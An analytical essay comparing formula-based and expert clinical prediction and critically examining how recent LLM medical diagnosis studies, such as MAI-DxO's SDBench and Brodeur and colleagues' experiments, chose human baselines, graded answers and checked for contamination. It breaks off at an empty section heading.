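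The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives probability p to everyone in a group where the event happens at rate q, the score for that group is q(1−q) + (p−q)². No forecaster who sees only the record can avoid the first term. The second term is the penalty for forecasting a probability other than the group's rate, and it is zero when p equals q.

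Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them will have the outcome. A table that assigns every patient a probability of 0.3 has a mean squared error of 0.21. An expert whose forecasts average 0.3 but alternate between 0.1 and 0.5 is always 0.2 away from the true rate, which adds 0.04 and brings the error to 0.25. The expert does worse than the table despite being unbiased. Averaging the forecasts of many such experts would bring them back to 0.3 and match the table's error, much as averaging helped Goldberg's 29 psychologists.

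The argument also answers a 1978 objection by Remus and Jenicke that Dawes measured success by correlation, which ignores that some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes replied that most decisions of this kind are about ranking candidates, and that his critics had not named any weighting of mistakes under which experts would do better. Recht's derivation goes further, because S can be any score. A hospital that considers a missed illness ten times as bad as a false alarm will act on lower probabilities, but it will still do best by starting from the group's rate.

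The derivation describes only the best forecast in hindsight, when q is known. Anyone building a rule has to estimate q from earlier patients and hope that later ones are similar. There may also be too few earlier patients to estimate q by counting. Grove and Meehl point out that ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 possible records, and Burgess's 21 factors make over two million, for 3,000 parolees. In practice a formula estimates most of the rates by adding up points. Recht lists other problems, including uninformative facts, missing data and rules that hospitals leave unchanged for decades while the patients change. So some rule can always at least match an expert who sees the same record, but the rule a hospital has bought may not. The argument also doesn't apply when an emergency doctor can see the patient and the rule has only a handful of findings.

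### The broken leg

Now suppose that a third forecaster sees the same 100 patients and notices something in ten of them that is not in the record and makes the outcome certain. This forecaster gives those ten a forecast of 1 and the other 90, of whom 20 will have the outcome, a forecast of 0.22. The score is about 0.156, much better than the table's 0.21. This is possible because the derivation applies only when patients with identical records get identical forecasts. Like Meehl's professor with the broken leg, these ten patients differ from the rest in a way the table leaves out, so its forecast is right for the group as a whole but too low for them.

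Meehl ended his book by saying that "always the actuary will have the final word", though he accepted that clinicians might notice things that no table contains. As Recht presents his argument, a clinician who says "this one is different" has made a prediction, and someone can count how often such predictions come true. People should follow them only if they come true more often than the table's, however sure the clinician feels.

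The result depends on how many of the ten "certain" patients turn out not to have the outcome. If three don't, the third forecaster still wins narrowly, with a score of about 0.20. If four don't, the score is about 0.22 and the table wins. Being right about six of the ten is still a real achievement, since the table predicts only three, but the forecaster loses by claiming certainty. A forecast of 0.6 for those ten patients would have scored about 0.20 and beaten the table.

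Meehl's side can also argue that if the fact behind an expert's exception turns up often enough, someone can add it to the record. The group of 100 then splits into ten patients with a rate of 1 and 90 with a rate of 0.22, and the table also scores 0.156. Dawes and colleagues recommend this even for impressions as subjective as how much an interviewer liked a candidate, because once the impression is in the formula, its value can be measured.

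Dawes tested whether exceptions to a cutoff were worth making in graduate admissions at Oregon. He told the committee that it would see only applicants who had passed a cutoff based on grades and test scores. He then included some who had failed but seemed to have a special strength. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cutoff with an unusual strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. An exception can look compelling until someone checks how many other cases have something similar.

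In the few other tests that Dawes and colleagues found, people who could see a rule's answer and change it did worse than the rule. In one, people had to pick which of two baseball players had won a most valuable player award, and researchers told them that the player whose team had finished higher won 70% of the time. Both baseball fans and people who knew less about the game got fewer answers right than they would have by always following the rule. The fans did worse than the others, apparently because they used the rule less often.

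Grove and Meehl themselves state the best reply on behalf of clinicians. Each decisive fact may be too rare to put in a formula, but there may be so many different ones that together they affect a sizeable share of patients. Meehl's method then has little to count, since each kind of exception is rare, and counting them all together could hide the good ones among the bad. Grove and Meehl answer that a leg in a cast is an unusually easy case. Anyone can see it and everyone knows how it affects a trip to the cinema, whereas a parole officer's hunch about a prisoner's character has neither advantage.

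The experiments may also not have let experts work as they normally do. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a set of notes last revised in 2025, contrasts this record with newer research in which people judge well by quick rules of thumb when problems are presented in a familiar form. The notes leave the conflict unresolved, but Dawes's results make it look smaller. If rough weights are nearly as good as the best ones, a rule of thumb that uses a few facts in the right direction should also do well, as long as the person applies it consistently.

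### What averages leave out

Recht accepts that rules usually win but questions what this shows. He argues that researchers nearly settled the result in advance by choosing questions with a few possible answers, turning people into machine-readable records, and judging everyone by an average. A family doctor or a trial judge may weigh benefits that nobody recorded, so the score can't include them. The person affected by a decision also cares more about their own outcome than about the average. Recht worries that if institutions keep handing such decisions to rules, practitioners will lose their skills and discretion, and people will have to fit themselves to what the records can capture.

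Grove and Meehl have a strong reply to the objection that group statistics are irrelevant to a single case. They imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, who can choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. The odds matter to him even though he plays only once. In the same way, a patient considering surgery wants to know how many others survived it.

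The reply does not answer Recht's other point, that counting can show which forecaster better predicts a recorded outcome but not whether it was the right outcome to record. If a parole formula predicts violations more accurately than a board, that does not show that violations are all the board should consider. Recht has the stronger position here, and it is compatible with Meehl's claim, which covered only questions with a short list of answers and an agreed way of checking them.

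Within those limits, even a very simple rule can beat an expert. Burgess counted points, and Dawes's formulas had random weights. These methods couldn't reason about a prisoner or a student, but they beat people who could. People had already done the parts that took understanding, by choosing the facts, recording them and deciding whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. The rule only had to combine the facts the same way every time, and consistency matters more than reasoning for that step. A win on such a task is therefore poor evidence of general ability by itself, even when the winner is an LLM.

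## Checking who the machine was compared with

A machine can outscore people because it is very good at a task, or because the test kept the people from doing as well as they usually do. In the older studies, researchers mostly ruled out the second explanation by giving the experts at least as much information as the formula. LLM studies can handicap doctors by making them work without the reference books they use every day, or by giving them cases they would normally refer to a specialist.

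Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Its developers have reported two comparisons with doctors on the same kind of case, one in a June 2025 preprint and one in *Science* in October 2026, and the doctors had different tools each time.

### A test in which the doctor has to ask

Earlier studies, including the one by Brodeur and colleagues, gave a model the whole text of a journal case at once, but real doctors have to decide what to ask and which tests to order. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) therefore turned 304 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences from 2017 to 2025 into a set of interactive exercises called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench.

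The person or AI system taking the test starts with a summary of a case in two or three sentences. One describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, which antibiotics had not helped. The test-taker can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

An LLM called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file, including the diagnosis, and releases a finding only when the test-taker asks for it specifically. A request for "blood work" is too vague, but a request for a complete blood count gets a result. It does not interpret results or give hints. In early trials it answered "Not Available" when the original doctors had never run a test, so people could tell they were on the wrong track. The researchers changed it to make up a realistic result that fits the rest of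 the case. A panel of physicians then reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

Every test has a price, which the researchers took mostly from a large US health system's 2023 price list. Each round of questions counts as a $300 visit. The running bill discourages test-takers from ordering every test. A second LLM, the Judge, then compares the diagnosis with the one in the journal and grades it from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

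This is a broader comparison than the ones Meehl studied, because it also tests whether the test-taker knows which facts to look for. But test-takers type requests and read replies, so a doctor cannot see how ill the patient looks. Seeing the patient probably helped emergency doctors do as well as decision aids.

### Five simulated doctors

MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) makes a single existing LLM play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish those diagnoses. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that contradicts it. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After a structured debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests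 or gives a diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. It got the diagnosis right for $795.

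The table shows the main results from the preprint. Stronger models have since replaced both GPT-4o and o3.

| Test-taker | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheapest of these settings | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

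Most of the accuracy came from o3, and the panel mainly reduced costs. The preprint's two best-known results come from different settings of MAI-DxO. One reached 80% accuracy and cost about 20% less than the doctors, while the other reached 85.5% and cost more than twice as much as the doctors. Quoting the 85.5% accuracy with the 20% saving would describe a system that nobody tested.

### How the human score moved

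The 21 doctors practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. They started from the same summaries as the AI systems and used the same Gatekeeper, through a text chat. They could not use search engines, LLMs or other online sources of medical information. Nori and colleagues had a good reason for the ban, since the journal's cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But the ban also took away sources that doctors normally rely on at work.

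The researchers set no time limit but asked each doctor to complete as many cases as possible. The doctors averaged 36 cases each, or about seven hours of work. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. Twelve minutes is short for a case puzzling enough to be published in a medical journal, and the instruction encouraged speed. Doctors whose cases cost more also tended to be more accurate, which suggests that thoroughness helped. Pay matters for the same reason, because a fee for each case encourages rushing and a bonus for correct answers encourages care.

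Even so, extra effort would probably not have closed the gap. The best of the 21 doctors got 41% of cases right, below GPT-4o's score and about half of o3's.

In June 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* put the system's accuracy at up to 85%, more than four times the physicians' rate. The version published in *Science* sixteen months later gave the doctors more help by letting them use textbooks and the internet, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). It also added 325 records of emergency department admissions. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives the scores for both sets of cases.

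| Cases | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 preprint, no outside resources | 19.9% | 85.5% | 65.6 |
| Journal cases, 2026 *Science* paper, with reference materials | 36.1% | 83.2% | 47.1 |
| Emergency department records, 2026 *Science* paper | 46.8% | 80.3% | 33.5 |

On the journal cases, the machine's score hardly changed, but it went from "more than four times" as accurate as the doctors to a little over twice as accurate. A ratio is very sensitive to a low human score, so the difference in percentage points is a better guide to how far ahead the machine is. That difference shrank by 18 points, almost entirely because the doctors scored higher.

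Reference materials are the obvious explanation for the improvement, but two studies a year apart can differ in other ways, including which doctors took part. Doctors who are allowed online can also look up the published case, which the ban was meant to prevent. If some of them found it, 36% is too high and the machine's real lead is larger. Either way, the first study understated what generalists can do with their usual tools, and the second still found a wide gap.

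The lead was smallest on the emergency department records, which *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes as closer in form to discharge summaries, the accounts hospitals write when patients leave. These patients are more like the ones a hospital sees every day than the journal's cases are, and the doctors did better with them. But the doctors were again generalists. An emergency physician would normally see these patients first, so a reader would want to know how many of the doctors had emergency experience. The researchers next plan to test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in the emergency waiting rooms of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

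### Whether both sides had the same cases

In the preprint, the doctors' 19.9% covers only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI scores cover all 304. This mismatch could exaggerate a machine's advantage if the people got the harder cases. It probably did not here, because Nori and colleagues also compared the systems on the 56 cases alone and found that the systems tended to do slightly better on those than on all 304.

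The 56 cases also helped test whether the models were relying on memory. An LLM's training data may include some of the journal's cases, which could give it the answers in advance. The researchers kept these cases from the system's developers until they had finished designing it, and most of the cases appeared after the models' training data ended. The models' strong results on them make memory an unlikely explanation for the lead.

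Chance is an unlikely explanation too. For a system that gets 80% of cases right, the margin of error is about 10 points in either direction with 56 cases, and about 4 or 5 with 304. A lead of 60 points is far larger than either margin. A lead of 5 points on 56 cases would be too small to show which side was better.

The doctors also worked alone. In its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO ran several panels on the same case and had another panel choose the best answer. Combining opinions also helps people, as it helped Goldberg's psychologists. The human equivalent would be several doctors who each work up the case and then agree on a diagnosis. The setting without a budget used one panel and still reached 81.9% accuracy, so combining several panels explains only a small part of the lead.

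### Whether generalists were the right people

The strongest objection is that generalists aren't expected to solve these cases alone. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors "weren't specialists working together on difficult cases". A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the tests that settle the diagnosis. In SDBench, the family doctor has to reach the diagnosis alone and gets no credit for sensibly referring the patient.

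Nori and colleagues accept much of this. They recruited generalists because the cases range across the whole of medicine, and they think it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master them all. An oncologist would have an advantage on the cancer cases but would be working outside their specialty on most of the others. They regard this breadth as the point of the result, since a single system combined a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. They leave open whether researchers should compare AI with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. They call their human comparison a first approximation, though they think it is informative for clinicians in remote places with few resources.

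In a rural clinic a day's travel from the nearest specialist, the alternative to the machine may really be one generalist with a textbook, and the *Science* comparison comes close to that situation. In a large teaching hospital the alternative is a team, and a win over generalists is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with that team.

SDBench cannot show that a machine is more accurate than the hospital team either. The journal's cases are the case records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, and the right answer is the published diagnosis. In effect, the hospital's staff score 100% by definition, however long they took and however many tests they ordered. A machine could match them with less time or money, but it can't beat them on accuracy. The "superhuman performance" that Nori and colleagues discuss therefore means outperforming individual doctors, and the evidence for that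 is strong when the doctors are generalists.

The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of people. The preprint's cases included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. Generalists spend much of their time on such patients, and recognising them is a large part of the skill, so a test without them leaves out work that generalists do well.

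### What reviewers have found in other studies

The problems with the first MAI-DxO comparison are common. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which documented small samples and samples of whoever was easy to recruit. The review also found that people and models often answered different sets of questions, and that researchers often did not report how uncertain their results were. Romero and colleagues add that the people who are easy to recruit are often graduate students, the researchers' own collaborators or online workers.

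The MAI-DxO preprint looks better than that in some respects. Its doctors were practising physicians with years of experience, and the researchers tested the AI systems on the doctors' cases as well as on the full set. But 21 people is still a small group, and their 764 diagnoses make their average more reliable without making the group more representative of doctors in general.

Romero and colleagues also object to the phrase "human level". On a set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the field average about 70%, and Romero and colleagues put the best models at 85% to 88%. Most people would score far lower than the experts, so a model that scored 60% could be far above human level or below it, depending on whom the researchers had recruited.

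Their proposal is to measure questions by how many people in the whole world could answer them. If a share p of the world's population would answer a question correctly, its difficulty is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is a fixed base. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer has difficulty 3. Researchers could then say that a system handles questions up to a certain difficulty in, for example, reasoning or knowledge, and the statement would not depend on who took a particular test.

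Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues estimate p. They start with public tests that have known human results, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They give an LLM each question, the share of test-takers who got it right and a description of those test-takers. The LLM then predicts how the world's population would do, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language. To check the method, they had the LLM predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and they report low errors for the best versions. This check is sensible but covers only people who took one of the tests, so the estimate for everyone else still depends on how accurately the LLM represents them.

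The scale would help most with claims about general ability. Compared with people, current AI systems rank higher on it in knowledge than in other abilities. It would be much less useful for a diagnostic tool, because almost nobody in the world could solve the journal's cases. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know how it compares with the person who would otherwise see the patient. A small group of the right doctors is more informative for that than an estimate for eight billion people.

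### Questions to put to a paper

A reader can check most of this in a paper's methods section, usually in the few paragraphs on how the researchers recruited and instructed the human participants.

- Who would do this work if the machine did not exist, and did the researchers test those people? If they tested someone else, the result may still be true but it answers a different question.
- How many people took part, and how did the researchers find them? The number of people matters separately from the number of answers.
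- What did the participants gain by being right? Look for how the researchers paid them, whether accuracy affected the pay, and how many minutes they spent on each case.
- Which of their usual tools could they use? If the researchers banned some, look for the reason and for a second comparison without the ban.
- Did people and machine start from the same material and answer the same cases? If not, look for a score on the cases they share.
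- Did the people work alone while the machine combined several attempts? A single attempt by the machine is the fairer match for a single person.
- How did the best person do? A system can beat the average of a group and still lose to several of its members.

These answers matter less when the machine's lead is large. On the journal's cases, generalists with reference materials scored about 16 points higher than generalists without them. A machine that beats doctors without references by 10 points may therefore not beat the same doctors at work, where they can look things up. MAI-DxO led by 66 points, and it still led by 47 against a much better baseline.

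## Checking how right answers were decided, and whether a simpler method would do

Before anyone can say that a machine beat a group of doctors, someone has to decide which answers were right. The older comparisons usually checked predictions against what later happened, such as whether a parolee violated parole, which didn't depend on the formula's prediction or the psychiatrist's. LLMs write free-form answers, such as a list of possible diagnoses or a treatment plan, and researchers often ask physicians to rate the answers.

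Checking answers against outcomes avoids relying on anyone's opinion, but it works only for questions that events can settle. In medicine, treatment can also change the outcome. If a tool warns that a patient is likely to die and the doctors then save the patient, the warning counts as a mistake.

Ratings can be used to judge advice that no later outcome will prove right or wrong. But a rating measures how closely an answer matches the raters' idea of a good one, and length or fluent writing can raise it too. A machine could lose marks for answers that are better than the raters' own. High ratings can therefore show that a machine gives answers experts approve of more often than other doctors do, but not that its answers are better than those of the experts who wrote the answer key.

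### Six experiments and a missing word

The 2024 preprint by Brodeur and colleagues had "superhuman" in its title, and a 2025 revision reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The word was gone when *Science* published the study in April 2026 as Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The evidence had hardly changed. One score rose from 86% to 89%, and the number of emergency patients fell from 79 to 76. The researchers also added the limitation that the model had not always clearly improved on earlier ones.

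Five of the experiments tested o1-preview, and the one on emergency patients tested o1. Brodeur and colleagues expect the newer models that replaced them to do at least as well, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

| Experiment | Cases | What counted as right | Model | Doctors | Grader agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published journal cases | 143 | The published diagnosis | In the model's list for 78.3% | Lower, on 101 of the cases | 0.66 |
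| Teaching cases | 20, in four stages | A 10-point scale for written reasoning | Full marks on 78 of 80 | Full marks on 28 of 80 | 0.89 |
| Management cases | 5 | A points list agreed by experts | 89% | 34% | 0.71 |
| Unpublished diagnostic cases | 6 | A points list | 97% | 74% | 0.42 |
| Probability estimates | 5 | Ranges based on medical literature | Smaller average error on 11 of 12 reported estimates | Smaller on 1 of 12 | Not graded |
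| Emergency patients, at triage | 76 | A final diagnosis taken from the full record | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% | 0.51 |

The last column shows κ, which measures how far two graders agreed beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. κ can be low even when graders usually agree, if nearly every answer gets the same mark. For the journal cases, two physicians also graded the model's plans for which tests to order next. They agreed on 87% of the plans, but κ was only 0.26 because nearly every plan got the top mark. Two graders who each gave the top mark at random 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time. For the emergency patients, the graders gave the same score from 0 to 5 to only 54% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. Some of those disagreements didn't affect the result, since 4 and 5 both counted as right.

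Two of the gains over doctors were not statistically significant. On the six unpublished cases, the model scored about 20 points higher than doctors using their usual resources, but the margin of error ran from slightly below zero to 41 points. With only six cases, a gap would have to be very large to be significant, so this is weak evidence in either direction. The other result matters more for safety. In the teaching cases, the model's first list typically included 92% of the diagnoses that would be dangerous to overlook, which was not significantly higher than the share for senior doctors, trainees or the older GPT-4. Even so, the *Science* abstract reports that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments".

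Only the emergency experiment used newly recruited doctors. In the other five, the researchers compared the model with doctors' results from earlier publications, one of them from 2021. This takes less work and keeps the cases the same, but different people had graded the doctors. If the earlier graders were stricter, the model would seem better relative to the doctors than it was. The new graders also graded only the model's answers, so they presumably knew a model had written them. Asking them to grade a sample of the doctors' old answers, mixed in with the model's, would show how much of any gap came from the grading.

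### What a points list rewards

The most quoted result is 89% against 34% on the management cases. Critics object to it in a letter to *Science*, reprinted in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. One question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points spread over 22 items. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. Nothing on the list loses points, so a doctor who names the four tests that matter most will score less than a machine that names everything. At least one other question, however, gives no points for clinically wrong choices.

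The critics found the same problem in the journal cases. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The graders marked the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark. The diagnosis score also gives full credit for the right answer anywhere in the list. On 101 cases, the model's first choice was right 66% of the time, and its top ten included the right answer 81% of the time.

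List-making probably doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 can write long lists too, and it scored only 42% on the management cases, less than half of o1-preview's score. Doctors who had GPT-4 to help them scored 41%. The newer model must have included many more of the items the experts wanted, although the scoring can't show how many useless ones came with them. (The critics' summary also claims that the doctors in the earlier studies had different cases. For the written cases this is wrong, because the model answered the same ones.)

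### Seventy-six emergency patients

The emergency experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers chose patients at random from two weeks at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, all admitted to a ward or intensive care. They took each patient's record at three points: triage, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is; the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission. At each point, the models o1 and GPT-4o and two specialists in internal medicine read the record as it stood and listed up to five likely diagnoses, a limit that kept anyone from scoring better by giving a longer list.

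Two other physicians, who also co-wrote the study, had already read each full record, including follow-up visits, and written down the final diagnosis. A diagnosis made this way is closer to an outcome than a rating is, because later tests and visits had often shown what was wrong. The same two physicians then graded the lists, so any quirk in how they read a record affected both the final diagnosis and the grades.

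The graders did not know who had written each list. Software extracted the diagnoses, spelled out the abbreviations and put everything in one format. An emergency physician checked 100 of the results and found one error. To test whether this hid the source, the researchers asked both graders to guess who had written each list. One grader answered "can't tell" 94% of the time. The other did so 84% of the time but guessed correctly for 15% of the lists, so this grader could recognise some of them and was right in more than nine out of ten guesses.

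The table gives the number of patients, out of 76, for whom each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 | 42 | 38 |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| Admission | 62 | 60 | 53 |

At triage, o1 was right for nine more of the 76 patients than Physician 1. With that many patients, o1's score of 67% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so its long-run rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 77%, and Physician 1's from about 44% to 66%.

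Those ranges overlap, but everyone judged the same patients, so the better test is to compare how many patients only o1 got right with how many only the physician got right. A lead of nine over Physician 1 could mean 13 patients against four, and two equally good diagnosticians would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time. It could also mean 18 against nine, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell which it was. In the researchers' own regression, the differences were significant at the first two stages but not at admission.

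Brodeur and colleagues emphasise that o1's lead was widest at triage, when doctors know least. That was true against Physician 1, but the lead over Physician 2 was widest after the emergency doctor's assessment. At admission, Physician 1 was seven patients ahead of Physician 2 and only two behind o1, so the gap between the two doctors was larger than the gap between o1 and the better doctor. Two doctors can't represent the whole profession, and *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, a critique of the press coverage, points out that neither was an emergency doctor.

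Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield also objects, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, that the researchers did not report which patients o1 got wrong. Readers therefore can't tell whether the errors were concentrated among, for example, elderly patients or people who don't speak English. The hospital had admitted every patient in the sample, so the experiment, like the first MAI-DxO study, couldn't measure false alarms.

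Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, makes a modest claim for the result in Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*. He thinks it shows that the models' diagnostic skill extends beyond tidy written cases to real records. The data support this, since o1 was ahead of both doctors at every stage, but they don't support a claim that its lead was large or precisely measured.

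### Cases the model may have seen before

As in the MAI-DxO study, the model's training data may have included the published cases. Researchers call this contamination, and a contaminated score measures memory as well as skill.

Brodeur and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing journal cases published before and after October 2023, when the data for o1-preview's main phase of training ended. The model listed the right diagnosis for 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, which works out at 87 of 109 and 25 of 34. The difference was not significant, but with only 34 later cases, the data are compatible with the model doing anywhere from ten points better on them to more than 20 points worse. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that contamination seems unlikely but that only a study of future patients could exclude it. A cautious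 reader can use 73.5%, the score on the later cases.

Two of the experiments avoided the problem. The six diagnostic cases come from a 1994 study, and researchers have kept them unpublished so that nobody could memorise them. The emergency records are private. The gap in both experiments was far smaller than the 55 points on the management cases.

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested memory directly by giving models the title and first sentence of a published case report and asking for the second sentence. The models' sentences bore little resemblance to the originals, and the models couldn't name the journal or the authors. This is good evidence against word-for-word recall, but a model that can't reproduce a report's wording could still associate an odd set of symptoms with its diagnosis.

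*LiveMedBench* (Li, 2026) collects new cases from online medical communities every week. Of the 38 LLMs tested, 84% did worse on cases from after their training data ended, and the best model scored 39.2%. Li attributes the drop to contamination. Newer cases may also be harder, or may depend on medical knowledge that didn't exist when the model was trained, so the drop is probably an upper estimate of the effect of memorization.

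A benchmark can also become too easy to be useful. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the model got every question right on MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. After a perfect score, the benchmark can't show that a later model is better. If any answers in the key are wrong, a perfect score also means the model gave those wrong answers.

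### Whether a simpler method would do

Meehl compared clinicians with formulas. LLM studies usually compare a model with people but not with a formula, so a reader can't tell whether a much simpler method would also have beaten the people. Brodeur and colleagues had some reason to leave the formula out, because no simple rule can produce a list of diagnoses for a puzzling patient, but a formula would have suited their probability experiment.

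In that experiment, the model and 553 clinicians estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test result. Under Bayes' rule, the correct odds after a positive result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of positive tests among sick people divided by the rate among healthy people. For a possible urinary tract infection, the reference range was 0–1% before the test and 0–8.3% after a positive result. The model's typical estimates were 15% and 90%, and the clinicians' were 20% and 80%.

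If we take the top of each reference range, a positive result multiplies the odds by about nine. That would raise the model's own starting estimate of 15% to about 61%, so the model started too high and also adjusted too far. It did much better on breast cancer, where its typical estimate after a positive test was 2.8%, compared with 50% for the clinicians and a reference range of 3–9%. On average the model estimated better than the clinicians, but someone with a table of published rates and a calculator would have done better than the model on the infection.

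The fullest recent comparison with conventional models is Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), *ClinicRealm*. It tested 15 LLMs, five older language models and 11 conventional models on forecasts such as whether a patient would die in hospital or return within 30 days. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, had concluded that LLMs made worse forecasts than conventional models trained on local data. Zhu and colleagues found that this was still true for some kinds of data but not others.

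They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is a perfect ranking.

| Forecast | Data | Model trained for the task | LLM without such training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Measurements from the whole stay | 94.3% (AdaCare) | 86.0% (GPT-4o) |
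| Readmission within 30 days | Measurements from the whole stay | 82.5% (LSTM) | 65.7% (GPT-5) |
| Death in hospital | Notes from the first 24 hours | 88.0% (GatorTron) | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |

On tables of measurements, the trained models easily beat the LLMs, but they had learned from 8,750 past patients, more than some hospitals can supply. When the researchers gave the conventional models only ten examples, GPT-4o beat the best of them, which reached 80.0% on deaths. LLMs are therefore attractive for a new or rare disease, but even then a conventional model can be enough. On records of 485 Covid patients from a hospital in Wuhan, a conventional model trained on ten examples ranked patients almost perfectly.

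The LLMs scored higher on written notes, but their lead was small relative to the margin of error. DeepSeek-R1 beat GatorTron by less than three points. The test used 200 patients, 20 of whom died, and a standard approximation puts the margin of error at about nine points for either model. DeepSeek-R1's result is still impressive, because it got there without the task-specific training that GatorTron had.

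A still higher score, 97.9%, came from predicting death from discharge summaries, which doctors write after the patient has recovered or died, so this isn't a forecast. The researchers deleted words such as "deceased", but they acknowledge that the rest of the text still reveals the outcome. The forecasts of death from measurements also used data from the whole stay, up to the moment the patient left or died. Of the forecasts of death, only the one based on the first day's notes resembles what a doctor would want from a tool.

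The LLMs also predicted readmission better from notes (87.6%) than the trained models did from measurements (82.5%). Meehl would have objected that the two had different data, so the LLMs' advantage may come from the notes. GPT-5 was worse at identifying deaths when given both kinds of data (92.0%) than when given the notes alone (97.6%). The experts in the older studies seldom gained from extra information either.

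Zhu and colleagues' conventional models range from decision trees to neural networks, and none is a score a nurse could add up by hand. Their results show that a model trained on local data still beats an LLM on tables of measurements, but they don't show how close a Burgess-style points score would come.

### Forecasts that are not probabilities

A high AUROC means only that a model ranks patients well. A model that reported half of each patient's true risk would have the same AUROC as one that reported the true risk, but a doctor who used it to treat everyone above 20% would miss patients whose true risk was between 20% and 40%. AUROC doesn't measure calibration. When a calibrated model gives patients a 30% risk, about 30% of them have the outcome.

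Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) warns about this in generative models trained on health records, which work differently from chatbots. To estimate a patient's risk of readmission, such a model might generate 100 possible futures for the patient and count those that include a readmission. If 60 do, it reports a 60% risk. That number describes the simulations, and nobody knows whether it also describes real patients until someone compares the forecasts with what happened. Stanford HAI recommends that comparison and four other checks, including separate results for rare events and a test on a different patient population.

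The same check applies to a percentage from a chatbot. The o1-preview model typically put the probability of an infection at 90% when it was at most 8.3%, and a doctor could not have told from the answer that it was wrong.

### Reading the clinician's own judgment

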